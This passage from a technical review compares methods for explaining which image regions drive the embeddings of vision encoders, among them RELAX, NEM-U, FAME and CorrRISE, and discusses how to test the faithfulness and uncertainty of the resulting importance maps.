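4. Keep the 10% of masks with the smallest distances and the 10% with the largest.
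5. Add up the masks in the first group and subtract those in the second.

In symbols, the score of a pixel is

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{n \in \text{nearest}} M_{ij}(n) - \sum_{n \in \text{farthest}} M_{ij}(n)$$

With 1,000 masks, each group contains 100 copies. If a region is visible in 80 of the nearest copies and 35 of the farthest, its score is 45. A region that the model ignores is visible in about half of each group, so its score is around 0 and there is no background score. Its score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.

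Meijer and Bos first tried to weight every mask by its distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so the weights hardly distinguished the masks. They then tried exponential weights, but these needed tuning for each image, and a few masks often dominated the map. Ranking the masks instead solved both problems.

The background score seems to have caused the first failure too. Subtracting the mean distance from every distance before weighting would have removed this background, however small the differences were. It would also have kept the size of the effect, which ranking discards. A map made by ranking looks equally strong whether the distances range over 0.5 or over 0.0001. If a model returned the same vector for every copy, the ranking would be arbitrary and the map would be noise.

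Discarding 80% of the masks loses little information. A map made from the middle of the ranking contained barely any signal, and widening the two groups beyond 10% each made no meaningful difference. The nearest and farthest masks separately gave almost the same pattern with opposite signs, so combining them mainly reduces noise.

To compare images, Meijer and Bos used the 1,000 class probabilities of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, instead of an ordinary embedding, because the meaning of each number is known. When they compared a bee with a fly, the wings increased the similarity and the stripes reduced it. In a photograph of a dog and a car, the car scored positively when the reference image showed another car and negatively when it showed another dog.

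Because the vector consists of these probabilities, a negative score for the stripes does not necessarily mean that the classifier uses them to tell bees from flies in particular. If the classifier is 98% sure of "bee", hiding the stripes can lower that probability and spread the difference over many other classes. The vector then moves closer to "fly", but also closer to "beetle" and perhaps "car". Using other insects as the foil would help to distinguish this general loss of confidence from a specific shift towards "fly".

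The deletion tests gave clearer results for two pictures of bees than for the bee and the fly. With the two bees, deleting the most important pixels first brought the distance close to its maximum once about 15% of the image was gone, while deleting random pixels changed little until about 55% was gone. With the bee and the fly, deleting the most fly-like pixels first had no more effect than deleting random ones. Meijer and Bos explain that the classifier was already confident that the picture showed no fly, so there was little similarity for the deletions to remove.

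They also used VGG16, an older classifier, to check that the map depends on the model. Shuffling the weights of the first layer reduced the correlation with the original map to 0.30, and shuffling those of the last layer reduced it to 0.09. But shuffling one particular layer by itself left a correlation of 0.92, which they could not explain. Adding noise to the input image hardly changed the maps, with average relative changes of 0.06 for the bee and the fly and 0.04 for the two bees.

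With CLIP and captions, the maps looked reasonable but less sharp, and there are no scores for them. In the most instructive example, a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the wheels stood out when between 1% and 10% of the image was visible. From 20% upwards, the map showed the car's body instead. This is the effect of the visible share described earlier, because wheels can suggest a bicycle when they appear almost alone, but not when they are attached to a car.

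Meijer and Bos write that they know of no earlier method for explaining individual decisions about embedded vectors, and they cite neither RELAX nor COCOA. With a single reference image as the corpus and no foil, COCOA already does what Distance Explainer was built to do, so only Distance Explainer's ranking is new.

### Pairs of faces

A face verification system embeds two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their embeddings' cosine similarity is above a threshold. A map can show which parts of the faces produced the match.

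CorrRISE, by Lu and others, adapts RISE to such pairs. According to *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), it computes the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the similarity of the two faces. Positive correlations form a map of similar regions, and negative ones form a map of dissimilar regions. In their own experiments, Zhang and Günther used 500 masks, each with ten black squares 30 pixels wide.

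A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so CorrRISE has no background score. In the earlier three-region example, the correlations are 0.912 for A, 0.348 for B and 0 for C, which the extractor ignores. Reducing every effect to a fifth leaves all three unchanged. Correlation, like ranking, therefore discards the size of the effect, so a reader can't compare the strength of two maps.

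Masking takes a lot of computation here too. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that another method, xFace, needs 2,260 forward passes for a single map. FAME changes the pixels gradually instead of covering them. In each of 500 steps, it computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels of one photograph, then changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 to lower the similarity. The map is the total change in each pixel, converted to grey and blurred. Gradients are usable here because two different photographs, unlike an image and itself, have a similarity below 1.

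This approach avoids black patches and the choice of a fill, but it may highlight pixels that are useful for fooling the network even if they contain nothing that normally makes the faces match. Zhang and Günther adapted the procedure from LOTS, a method that one of them had helped to design for adversarial attacks, which fool a network with small changes to the input. RISE uses large, smooth masks partly to avoid such effects. Zhang and Günther report that the maps are competitive with those of other methods, but they doubt that a map of dissimilar regions always makes sense. For two different people, it is hard to say which part of the face ought to differ most.

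FAME's implementation treats the lengths of the embeddings as constants when it computes the gradient, so it follows the gradient of their inner product rather than that of their exact cosine similarity. It can therefore lower the inner product by shortening an embedding without changing its direction.

### Label-free feature importance

The inner product is also the basis of the method by Crabbé and van der Schaar. For an image $x$ and an altered copy $\tilde x$, they define

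$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x) \rangle = \sum_{d} f(x)_d\, f(\tilde x)_d$$

This is a single number, so Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and similar methods can explain it without labels. The user only has to wrap the encoder in a short function.

Many explanation methods are linear, meaning the map for a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their maps. With such a method, the map for $g_x$ is the sum of the maps for all coordinates, each weighted by that coordinate's value in the original embedding. Coordinates whose value is zero contribute nothing, which removes some of the noise that spoils the plain average of the coordinate maps.

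Crabbé and van der Schaar examined whether the separate maps contain useful information that the sum hides. They used networks whose training encourages each coordinate to represent a separate property, such as the position or size of a shape. Even in these networks, the individual maps were hard to interpret. Stronger encouragement did not reliably make the maps more distinct, and on one dataset they became more alike.

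Plain gradients, however, work badly with this definition. At the original image, the gradient of $g_x$ is half the gradient of the embedding's squared length:

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\, g_x(\tilde x)\Big|_{\tilde x = x} = \tfrac12 \nabla_x \|f(x)\|^2$$

Suppose the embedding is (3, 4), and brightening a pixel raises the first number at rate 4 and lowers the second at rate 3. The weighted sum is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the pixel gets no importance, although brightening it turns the embedding as much as any change of that size can. The gradient map shows only what affects the embedding's length, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

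Integrated Gradients doesn't have this defect, because it computes most of its gradients at images whose embeddings differ from the original's. It moves in small steps from a baseline image, such as a blurred copy, to the original and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's total change between the baseline and the original.

#### Completeness

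A method is complete if its importance scores add up to the explained output minus a baseline value. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that if a method is both linear and complete, the label-free scores $b_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0$$

For Integrated Gradients, $b_0$ is the inner product of the original's embedding with the baseline's. In the three-region example, the embedding is $(2A, B)$ and the original's is (2, 1), so $g_x = 4A + B$. The Shapley values are 4, 1 and 0. They add up to 5, the squared length of (2, 1), because a blank image gives 0.

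With cosine similarity, the Shapley values are 0.724, 0.276 and 0, which add up to 1. Completeness still holds, as Lin and colleagues note for similarity scores in general. The total is now 1 minus the baseline's similarity to the original, provided that the baseline's embedding isn't the zero vector. But the values can no longer be interpreted as a weighted sum of coordinate maps, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the copy's embedding, which varies between copies. Dividing the dot product by the original's squared length instead would give 0.8 and 0.2 for the first two values.

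RELAX scores don't have to add up to such a total. In the earlier photograph of ten birds, any one of which is enough to keep the similarity at 1, each bird's average effect was 0.002, so the ten effects add up to only 0.02. The Shapley value gives each bird 0.1, which adds up to 1. But completeness only fixes the total, so a method that gave the whole amount to one corner pixel would also be complete.

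#### Invariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar also show that their scores are invariant under symmetries of the embedding space, which for the inner product are rotations and reflections. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, then $\langle Qf(x), Qf(\tilde x)\rangle = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle$, so two encoders that differ only by $Q$ get identical maps. This is the right behaviour for an encoder like SimCLR, because its loss is the same for both encoders.

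Cosine similarity has the same invariance, and it also doesn't change if we rescale the embeddings, even by a different factor for each image. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 multiplies the inner-product scores by 100, which preserves their ranking, but using a different factor for each masked copy could change the ranking.

Adding the same vector to every embedding can change both measures. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding 10 to the first number of each raises the similarity to 0.96. A linear classifier could compensate for the shift by adjusting its constant term, so the original and shifted encoders would be equally accurate but have different maps.

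The choice between the two measures may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiments with inner products instead of cosine similarity. With RISE masks on ImageNet, the insertion score for similarity to the original was 0.414 with inner products and 0.396 with cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.627 and 0.630. The difference was larger with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, where the scores were 0.343 and 0.403.

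Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and CIFAR-10 photographs. Replacing the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with a baseline moved the embedding much further than replacing random ones, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three. They measured the movement as a distance, so a change in the embedding's length counted as much as a change in its direction.

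### NEM-U: one pass through a second network

All the methods so far explain each new image from scratch. NEM-U instead learns from many images what a good mask looks like. It attaches a masking network, based on the common segmentation network U-Net, to the frozen encoder. The masking network takes the encoder's intermediate layers as input and outputs a mask $m$ with a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Training uses unlabelled images and adjusts only the masking network, which has 9 to 10 million parameters.

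The training objective balances two aims. The visible part of the image should have nearly the same embedding as the whole, and the mask should show as little as possible. Let $h$ be the embedding of the original, $h_m$ that of the visible part $x \odot m$, and $h_{1-m}$ that of the hidden part $x \odot (1-m)$. With cosine similarity, the published loss for one image is

$$L = -\left(\lambda_1 + s(h_m, h_{1-m})\right) s(h, h_m) + \lambda_2 \|m\|_1$$

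where $\|m\|_1$ measures how much the mask shows. Møller and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$.

Møller and colleagues say they penalise the similarity $s(h_m, h_{1-m})$ to get masks closer to pure zeros and ones, because a half-transparent mask leaves the same object faintly visible in both parts and so makes their embeddings alike. But the printed formula rewards this similarity. If $s(h, h_m)$ is 0.9, the first part of the loss is −1.53 when the two parts have a similarity of 0.2 and −2.07 when it is 0.8. Training lowers the loss, so it would favour the higher similarity. The sign may be wrong only in the paper and not in the code, but anyone who implements NEM-U from the formula should check it.

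NEM-U took 0.002 seconds per image on one graphics card, about 1,000 times faster than RELAX, which took 2.048 seconds. Integrated Gradients with the label-free definition took 0.072 seconds. These times exclude training. For the MS COCO photographs, training ran ten times through 10,000 images. Each step embeds the original, the visible part and the hidden part, and sends gradients back through the encoder for two of them. Training therefore takes about 500,000 passes through the encoder, roughly as much computation as 170 RELAX maps, so NEM-U saves computation only for someone who needs hundreds of maps from the same encoder.

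To compare accuracy, Møller and colleagues measured how well the maps match boxes that people drew around objects. The rank score takes as many of the top pixels as the boxes contain and counts the share that fall inside. The mass score is the share of all importance that falls inside. These are the results on PASCAL VOC:

| Encoder | Rank, RELAX | Rank, NEM-U | Mass, RELAX | Mass, NEM-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
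| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 0.719 | 0.691 | 0.599 | 0.823 |
| DINO | 0.761 | 0.738 | 0.642 | 0.749 |
| SwAV | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.589 | 0.736 |
| SimCLR | 0.709 | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.710 |

RELAX ranks pixels slightly better than NEM-U, and its lead grows to as much as 0.10 on MS COCO. NEM-U has higher mass scores, but a RELAX map gives some importance to nearly every pixel, which lowers its mass score even if the ranking is right. Møller and colleagues advise reading a NEM-U mask as an unordered set of pixels, since the network isn't trained to rank them. Integrated Gradients had lower rank scores than both, between 0.51 and 0.58.

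### Errors of the masking network

A RELAX map can be noisy, but using more masks reduces the noise. In NEM-U, a separate masking network predicts the map, and more computation at that stage can't correct a bad prediction. The masking network may fail on images unlike its training images. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the training images bias the masks, and the masks looked noticeably different after training on MS COCO than on PASCAL VOC.

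The results also depend on the settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which Møller and colleagues chose by looking at the masks. In their own experiments, halving $\lambda_2$ lowered the mass score on PASCAL VOC from 0.823 to 0.479 for the ResNet-50 trained with labels, although they describe the method as robust to changes in these settings.

Fortunately, a user can check each mask with two more passes through the encoder, one for the visible part and one for the hidden part. Møller and colleagues report the average similarity of both to the original:

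| Encoder and dataset | Share shown | Similarity of visible part | Similarity of hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, PASCAL VOC | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| SwAV, PASCAL VOC | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| SimCLR, MS COCO | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

For DINO, the masks keep most of what the embedding depends on. For SwAV and SimCLR, the part that the mask discards reproduces the embedding better than the part it keeps, so the dark area isn't irrelevant background. The masks still aren't wrong, because the loss favors a small region that nearly suffices to reproduce the embedding, and 6% of an image with a similarity of 0.82 may be a good answer.

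### The methods side by side

The numbers of passes below are those of the published experiments. For COCOA and CorrRISE, the table assumes random masks.

| Method | Question asked | Access needed | Encoder passes per image | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | What keeps the image close to itself? | Embeddings | 3,001 | Converges to an average over the chosen masks | Slow, and allows only one comparison |
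| COCOA | What makes it similar to the corpus and not the foil? | Embeddings and two sets of images or captions | 5,000, plus the corpus and foil once | Same as RELAX, with a bound on the error from the foil sample | The answer depends on the foil |
| Distance Explainer | What brings two items together or apart? | Embeddings | About 1,000 | Converges to a difference in visibility | Discards the size of the effect |
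| CorrRISE | Which regions raise or lower the similarity of two faces? | Embeddings | 500 | Converges to a correlation | Discards the size of the effect |
| FAME | Which pixels must change to make two faces less similar? | Gradients | 500 forward and 500 backward | None | May show adversarial changes |
| Label-free Integrated Gradients | What contributes to the inner product with the original? | Gradients | About 50 forward and 50 backward | Scores add up to the squared length minus a baseline | Mixes length with direction |
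| NEM-U | Which small part nearly preserves the embedding? | Gradients, inner layers and training images | 1 after training | None for a new image | The masking network can be wrong |

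## Testing whether a map shows what the encoder uses

An importance map can look convincing but misrepresent what the encoder uses. Suppose an encoder recognises cows by the grass around them. A map that highlights the cow is plausible, because most people would also point to the cow, but it is unfaithful, because hiding the cow would hardly change the embedding. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, warn that unfaithful maps can create a false sense of security by making a model seem to use the right evidence when it uses noise or an irrelevant cue.

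Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained encoder uses, so there is no known correct map to check against. Tests instead compare a map with substitutes such as object labels, the effect of removing regions, or people's opinions.

### Overlap with labelled objects

Overlap tests use boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on an object. Top-k intersection measures how many of the k highest-scoring pixels do. Relevance rank accuracy is the rank score from the NEM-U comparison. A RELAX map isn't specific to a class, so Wickstrøm and colleagues merged all the labelled objects in an image into one target.

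They tested RELAX on ResNet-50 encoders, which were standard at the time, using 1,000 images from each dataset and three runs with new masks. These are the pointing-game scores, with the mean of the coordinate gradients as the baseline:

| Encoder | PASCAL VOC, RELAX | PASCAL VOC, gradients | MS COCO, RELAX | MS COCO, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 86.6% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 67.1% |
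| SimCLR | 85.2% | 75.9% | 68.7% | 59.9% |
| SwAV | 84.7% | 76.3% | 67.8% | 60.0% |

The table follows the journal version. In the 2021 preprint, Wickstrøm and colleagues gave the same numbers with the dataset names swapped, and they didn't mention the change in the journal version. The journal version gives relevance rank scores for RELAX of 69% to 70% on PASCAL VOC and 52% to 56% on MS COCO. Its labels are probably right, because Møller and colleagues later got 71% to 72% on PASCAL VOC with the same kinds of encoder. The preprint's comparison of black and noise fills has the same swapped names, so the scores of around 70% given earlier for PASCAL VOC are probably for MS COCO.

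RELAX beat five gradient methods on all three overlap scores, for every encoder and dataset. The gap was much larger with ViT. On PASCAL VOC, for example, RELAX scored 85.2% and plain gradients scored 46.2%. However, the gradient methods are weak baselines because they all build on the mean of the coordinate gradients, in which opposite effects cancel.

The scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs, but all three runs used the same 1,000 images, so this variation comes from the masks alone. A different sample of images would typically move a score of 86.6% by about 1.1 points. The lead over gradients is larger than that, but the 1.4-point difference between the supervised encoder and SimCLR on PASCAL VOC could easily be due to the choice of images.

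The choice of masks can affect a map's score as much as the choice of explanation method. The journal version also includes scores for masks made of square blocks. With a block size of 20, the supervised encoder's pointing-game score on MS COCO rose from 72.6% to 79.1%, a bigger gain than switching from gradients to RELAX gave. With a block size of 16, SimCLR's score fell from 68.7% to 60.8%. The encoders did not change, so the differences come entirely from how the maps were made.

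A high score may also reflect where photographers put their subjects. If the merged objects cover 40% of an image, a random pixel lands on them 40% of the time, and the central pixel probably does so more often. Wickstrøm and colleagues don't report scores for random or central pixels, so it's hard to know how much of the 86.6% requires information about the encoder.

The most serious problem with overlap tests, as in the earlier boat example, is that they count a correct map as a miss if the encoder relies on the background. They therefore measure plausibility, and they measure faithfulness only if the encoder relies on the labelled objects.

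Arrighi and colleagues also measured overlap, for ResNet-50 classifiers that they had trained with three different losses. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers. Supervised contrastive loss pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label, and triplet loss compares each image with one image of its own class and one of another. The pointing-game scores for Grad-CAM were 0.84 with cross-entropy, 0.85 with supervised contrastive loss and 0.67 with triplet loss. The lower score with triplet loss is probably real, although Arrighi and colleagues call the overlap results inconclusive because of their high variance. The standard deviations, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.47, are almost exactly those of individual hits and misses at these hit rates. The error of the average is much smaller, about 0.02 for 500 images.

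### Removal tests that use a classifier

Removal tests measure how changing the image affects a model. A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots a classifier's probability for the original class. With a good map, the probability falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion tests described earlier add pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

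Wickstrøm and colleagues used a related measure, monotonicity, which is the correlation between the absolute importance scores and the uncertainty in a classifier's probability estimates. They used AlexNet as the classifier and repeated the test with VGG13. Filtered RELAX sets the scores of uncertain pixels to zero. Higher percentages are better:

| Method | Labels, AlexNet | SimCLR, AlexNet | SwAV, AlexNet | Labels, VGG13 | SimCLR, VGG13 | SwAV, VGG13 |
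|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 18.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Filtered RELAX | 23.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 29.3 | 26.1 | 18.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.6 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Plain gradients | 12.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 12.8 |

RELAX does well here, although Grad-CAM beats its unfiltered version for the supervised encoder with AlexNet. For SimCLR, whether filtering helps depends on the classifier, since it improves results with AlexNet but worsens them with VGG13.

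That results from a flaw in the design. Neither AlexNet nor VGG13 is the encoder that the map explains. If SimCLR used the grass and AlexNet used the cow, a correct map of SimCLR would get a low score. The test shows whether the map highlights pixels that matter to AlexNet, which is evidence about SimCLR only if the two networks use the same regions.

Lin and colleagues avoided this flaw by putting a linear classifier on top of the encoder they were explaining (for X-rays, they used the network's own last layer). They explained similarity to the original with RELAX and with two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and its relative GradientSHAP. These are the results for images of the class whose probability they measured:

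| Map | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | CIFAR-10, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.403 | 0.249 | 0.631 | 0.513 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.409 | 0.131 | 0.500 | 0.244 | 0.691 | 0.523 |
| Random order | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

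All three methods beat a random order, but RELAX has the worst deletion score of the three on every dataset, and its insertion score is clearly the best only on CIFAR-10. So when the gradient methods explain a similarity instead of an average coordinate, RELAX's large lead in the overlap tests doesn't carry over to a removal test on the right encoder.

Even this test covers only part of the embedding. A linear classifier may give no weight to a direction that strongly affects image search. Removing the image region that affects the embedding along that direction would then leave the class probability unchanged.

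### Recent removal results for classifiers

Two studies from 2026 show how much removal scores depend on the details of the test. Both concern classifiers only. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, explained four classifiers with RISE, using 4,000 random masks, and with a method suited to each network. For ViT-Tiny this was attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, and for the others it was Grad-CAM. One dataset contained maps of faulty chips on silicon wafers, and the other contained photographs of products that were either good or defective. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

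| Network | Wafers, suited method | Wafers, suited method, blur | Wafers, RISE | Products, suited method | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On wafers, RISE performs best by a wide margin for all four networks. But RISE and the deletion test both remove pixels by setting them to zero, which gives RISE an advantage. When Jia and colleagues removed pixels by blurring them instead, ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third among the suited methods. They did not repeat the blur test with RISE, so its lead may depend partly on the deletion test also using zeros.

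On product photographs, RISE loses for three of the four networks, and the insertion scores suggest a reason. For DenseNet-121 with RISE, insertion is 0.937 and deletion is 0.938, so the probability of "defective" stays high whether the test reveals pixels or removes them. The classifier may label nearly any altered photograph as defective. If so, no order of removal can produce a low deletion score, and the test is a poor measure of the maps.

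Overlap and deletion scores can also rank maps differently. The product photographs come with outlines of the defects. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlap with these outlines more than the other networks' Grad-CAM maps do (0.244 against 0.141 for the next best), but they have the worst deletion score of the suited methods. Each product result comes from a single trained network, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

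Arrighi and colleagues used deletion to compare their three ways of training. On ImageNet photographs with Grad-CAM, the score was 0.17 for cross-entropy, 0.10 for supervised contrastive loss and 0.19 for triplet loss. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.37, 0.27 and 0.32, in the same order. (Their text describes the area under the probability, for which lower is better, but their printed formula gives the area under the drop in probability, for which higher would be better.) For the contrastive networks, they trained a classifier on top of the embedding and explained its class score, so the results don't show how well Grad-CAM explains an embedding.

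Arrighi and colleagues suggest that networks trained with supervised contrastive learning may just respond more reliably to damaged images, which would improve the measurement without necessarily making the maps more faithful. A network whose confidence collapses after any damage would also get a low deletion score, even with a random map. Comparing each network's score with its score for a random deletion order would help separate the effect of the map from the effect of the network's response to damage.

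### A removal test for embeddings

An encoder doesn't need a classifier for a removal test, because the similarity to the original can take the place of the class probability. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their maps in a similar way, using the distance between embeddings. A version for RELAX could work as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their average importance.
2. Remove the highest-ranked region, embed the copy, and record its cosine similarity to the original.
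3. Remove the next region as well, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Do the same with many random orders and average their curves.
5. Plot both curves and measure the area between them.

For the three-region example with the embedding $(2A, B)$, RELAX ranks A first, B second and C last. The similarities calculated earlier for its eight masks give these curves:

| Regions removed | Order from the map (A, B, C) | Average of all orders | Reverse order (C, B, A) |
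|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.316 | 0.576 | 0.798 |

The map's order has the smallest area of all six possible orders. If region A showed the lawn and region B showed a dog, the same map would count as a miss in the pointing game, because its peak is on the lawn.

This test uses only the order of the scores. A map with scores of 100, 1 and 0 would get the same result as one with 3, 2 and 1, so the test can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right. It also needs the random curve for each encoder, because if hiding any part of an image greatly changes the embedding, the curve falls quickly even when the map is useless.

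For a 7 by 7 grid, one order takes 49 embeddings, and 20 random orders take about 980. The test therefore takes about a third as many embeddings as the RELAX map.

A test that blacks out regions and measures cosine similarity favours RELAX, which uses the same masking and similarity measure to make its map. Lin and colleagues had this problem when they scored maps by the same difference in similarity that COCOA explains. COCOA came first for every model, dataset and attribution method, which they acknowledge is unsurprising. Such a test can reveal a programming error, but doing well on it isn't independent evidence that a method is better than others.

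A fairer test would try several fills that the method didn't use, such as blur and average colours, and report all the curves. It could also replace cosine similarity with something users care about, such as, for an image search, the share of the original's ten nearest neighbours that the altered copy still retrieves. If the map does better than a random order under all these conditions, the result is unlikely to depend on one kind of damage.

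### Randomised weights

A map can look like a good explanation even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Arrighi and colleagues note that methods working directly on pixels react strongly to generic edges. Because edges outline objects, the resulting map can look like an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) studies this problem. One of its checks is to replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the encoder learned in training.

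Randomisation can cover the whole network or one layer at a time. When Meijer and Bos shuffled single layers of VGG16, most of the resemblance disappeared for the first and last layers but not for one layer in between. Wickstrøm and colleagues did not report a randomisation test for RELAX's importance maps.

The maps can remain partly related after randomisation. Suppose it turns the extractor $(2A, B)$ into $(A, 2B)$. After subtracting the mean similarity, the scores of A, B and C change from 0.362, 0.138 and 0 to 0.138, 0.362 and 0. The two maps have a correlation of 0.25 because neither extractor uses C. The same can happen in real images, for example where black masks cover an area that is already black.

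Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The unreversed Euclidean distance, which ranks the ignored region first, also has a correlation of 0.25 before and after this change, so the test can't distinguish the correct ranking from its reverse.

A map should depend on the image as well as on the weights. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer for their ResNet-18. Small changes to the image barely altered these maps. Their average similarity was 0.834, about the same as for ViT-Tiny's much more faithful maps. Stability under noise is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a method that produces the same map for every image is perfectly stable.

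### Planted evidence with a known answer

To check a map against a known answer, one can build a case in which one knows what the encoder uses. For example, one could stamp a small code on every training photograph and keep it visible in both variants that SimCLR has to match. The network could then match the variants by their code, much as it could otherwise match them by colour. A faithful map should peak on the code.

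Training doesn't guarantee that the network uses the code, so this needs a separate check. If swapping the codes of two photographs also swaps their embeddings, the network relies on the codes, and a correct map should highlight them. If the embeddings don't change with the codes, a map that ignores the codes may be right. Scanned documents provide a natural version of this test because many have codes specific to their class. However, nobody controlled how much the classifiers depended on those codes.

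A simpler test requires no training. It can use any encoder, with an added step that paints the left half of every image black before the encoder receives it. The combined extractor can't use the left half, so a correct RELAX map should be zero there once the mean similarity is subtracted, apart from sampling error. Pixels within 70 pixels of the visible half are an exception, because they can share grid cells with it. In an image 224 pixels wide, this leaves about 42 columns on the far left that should be close to zero.

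This test would catch a method that highlights a cow because it looks important, even when the extractor has no access to it. It wouldn't show whether the method finds everything in the right half that the extractor does use. Checking that requires an extractor with a known mechanism, such as HOG, or a planted cue that the encoder is known to use. One large, isolated cue is also easier to find than the overlapping and redundant cues in ordinary photographs, so tests with planted cues are better at exposing bad methods than at proving that a good one works everywhere.

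### Human preference

Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked 13 people to compare maps for 10 photographs from PASCAL VOC. For each photograph, the participants saw six maps in random order and had to choose one. The 130 votes were:

| Map | Votes |
|---|---|
| RELAX | 79 |
| Filtered RELAX | 29 |
| Plain gradients | 9 |
| Guided gradients | 8 |
| Smoothed gradients | 4 |
| Random noise | 1 |

The two versions of RELAX got 83% of the votes. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered an object to maps that followed its edges, and for some images they disagreed with most of the maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that most participants came from one country and a narrow age range, and that some may have wanted to choose several maps or none. The 130 votes also aren't independent, since each person voted ten times.

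This study wouldn't test faithfulness even with more participants. The instructions asked which map agreed most with "how you would explain the important content in the given image". Participants could answer that from their own view of the photograph, without knowing that an encoder exists. For the encoder that relies on grass, most people would presumably choose the map that highlights the cow, although that map is wrong for this encoder.

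People could instead use the maps to make predictions. A participant could see a photograph, its map and two altered copies, then guess which copy's embedding is closer to the original's. The encoder's embeddings determine the correct answer, and a control group without maps would show how well people guess from the photographs alone. If people guessed better with the maps, the maps would be giving them accurate information about the encoder, whether or not they liked how the maps looked.

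## Measuring the uncertainty of an importance map

When people ask how uncertain an importance map is, they may mean any of three things:

- **Sampling error:** how far is a pixel's estimated score from the score that unlimited masks would give?
- **Variation between masks:** how much does the similarity to the original differ from one masked copy to the next?
- **Repeatability:** if we ran the method again with new masks, would it call the same pixel important?

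Wickstrøm and colleagues present RELAX's uncertainty map as a safeguard against trusting an explanation too much. The map measures variation between masks, so readers can't use it to judge whether 3,000 masks were enough. Their later method, REPEAT, addresses repeatability.

### The variance in RELAX

The journal version defines the uncertainty of a pixel as

$$U_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[(s(h,\bar h) - \bar R_{ij})^2\,M_{ij}\right]$$

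This is the squared gap between a copy's similarity and the pixel's importance, with more weight on copies that show the pixel. The pseudocode uses the divided score $\hat r_{ij}$ as the importance and also divides the result by the pixel's total visibility:

$$\hat U_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)\,(s_n - \hat r_{ij})^2}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

(It subtracts 1 from the denominator, which makes no practical difference.) The result is the variance of the similarity among the copies in which the pixel is visible.

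In the three-region example with the embedding $(2A, B)$, the copies that show C have similarities 1, 0.894, 0.447 and 0, with a mean of 0.585 and a variance of 0.157. The copies that show A have similarities 1, 1, 0.894 and 0.894, so their variance is only 0.003. For B, the variance is 0.076. C therefore looks like the most uncertain region, although the extractor ignores it and its true importance is not in doubt. Its variance is high because A and B are each visible in some of the copies that show C and hidden in others.

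Using more masks reduces the sampling error, but it only makes the estimate of this variance more precise and doesn't lower the variance itself. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, the standard error of the divided score is $\sqrt{U/(pN)}$, because about $pN$ of the $N$ masks show the region. The table compares the three kinds of uncertainty. A region counts as important if its score is above the average of the three regions.

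| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between masks | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.157 |
| Standard error, 100 masks | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.056 |
| Standard error, 3,000 masks | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Runs that call it important, 100 masks | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Runs that call it important, 3,000 masks | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Region C has the highest variance, but its label is the same in every run. Only region B's label changes between runs, and only when there are few masks.

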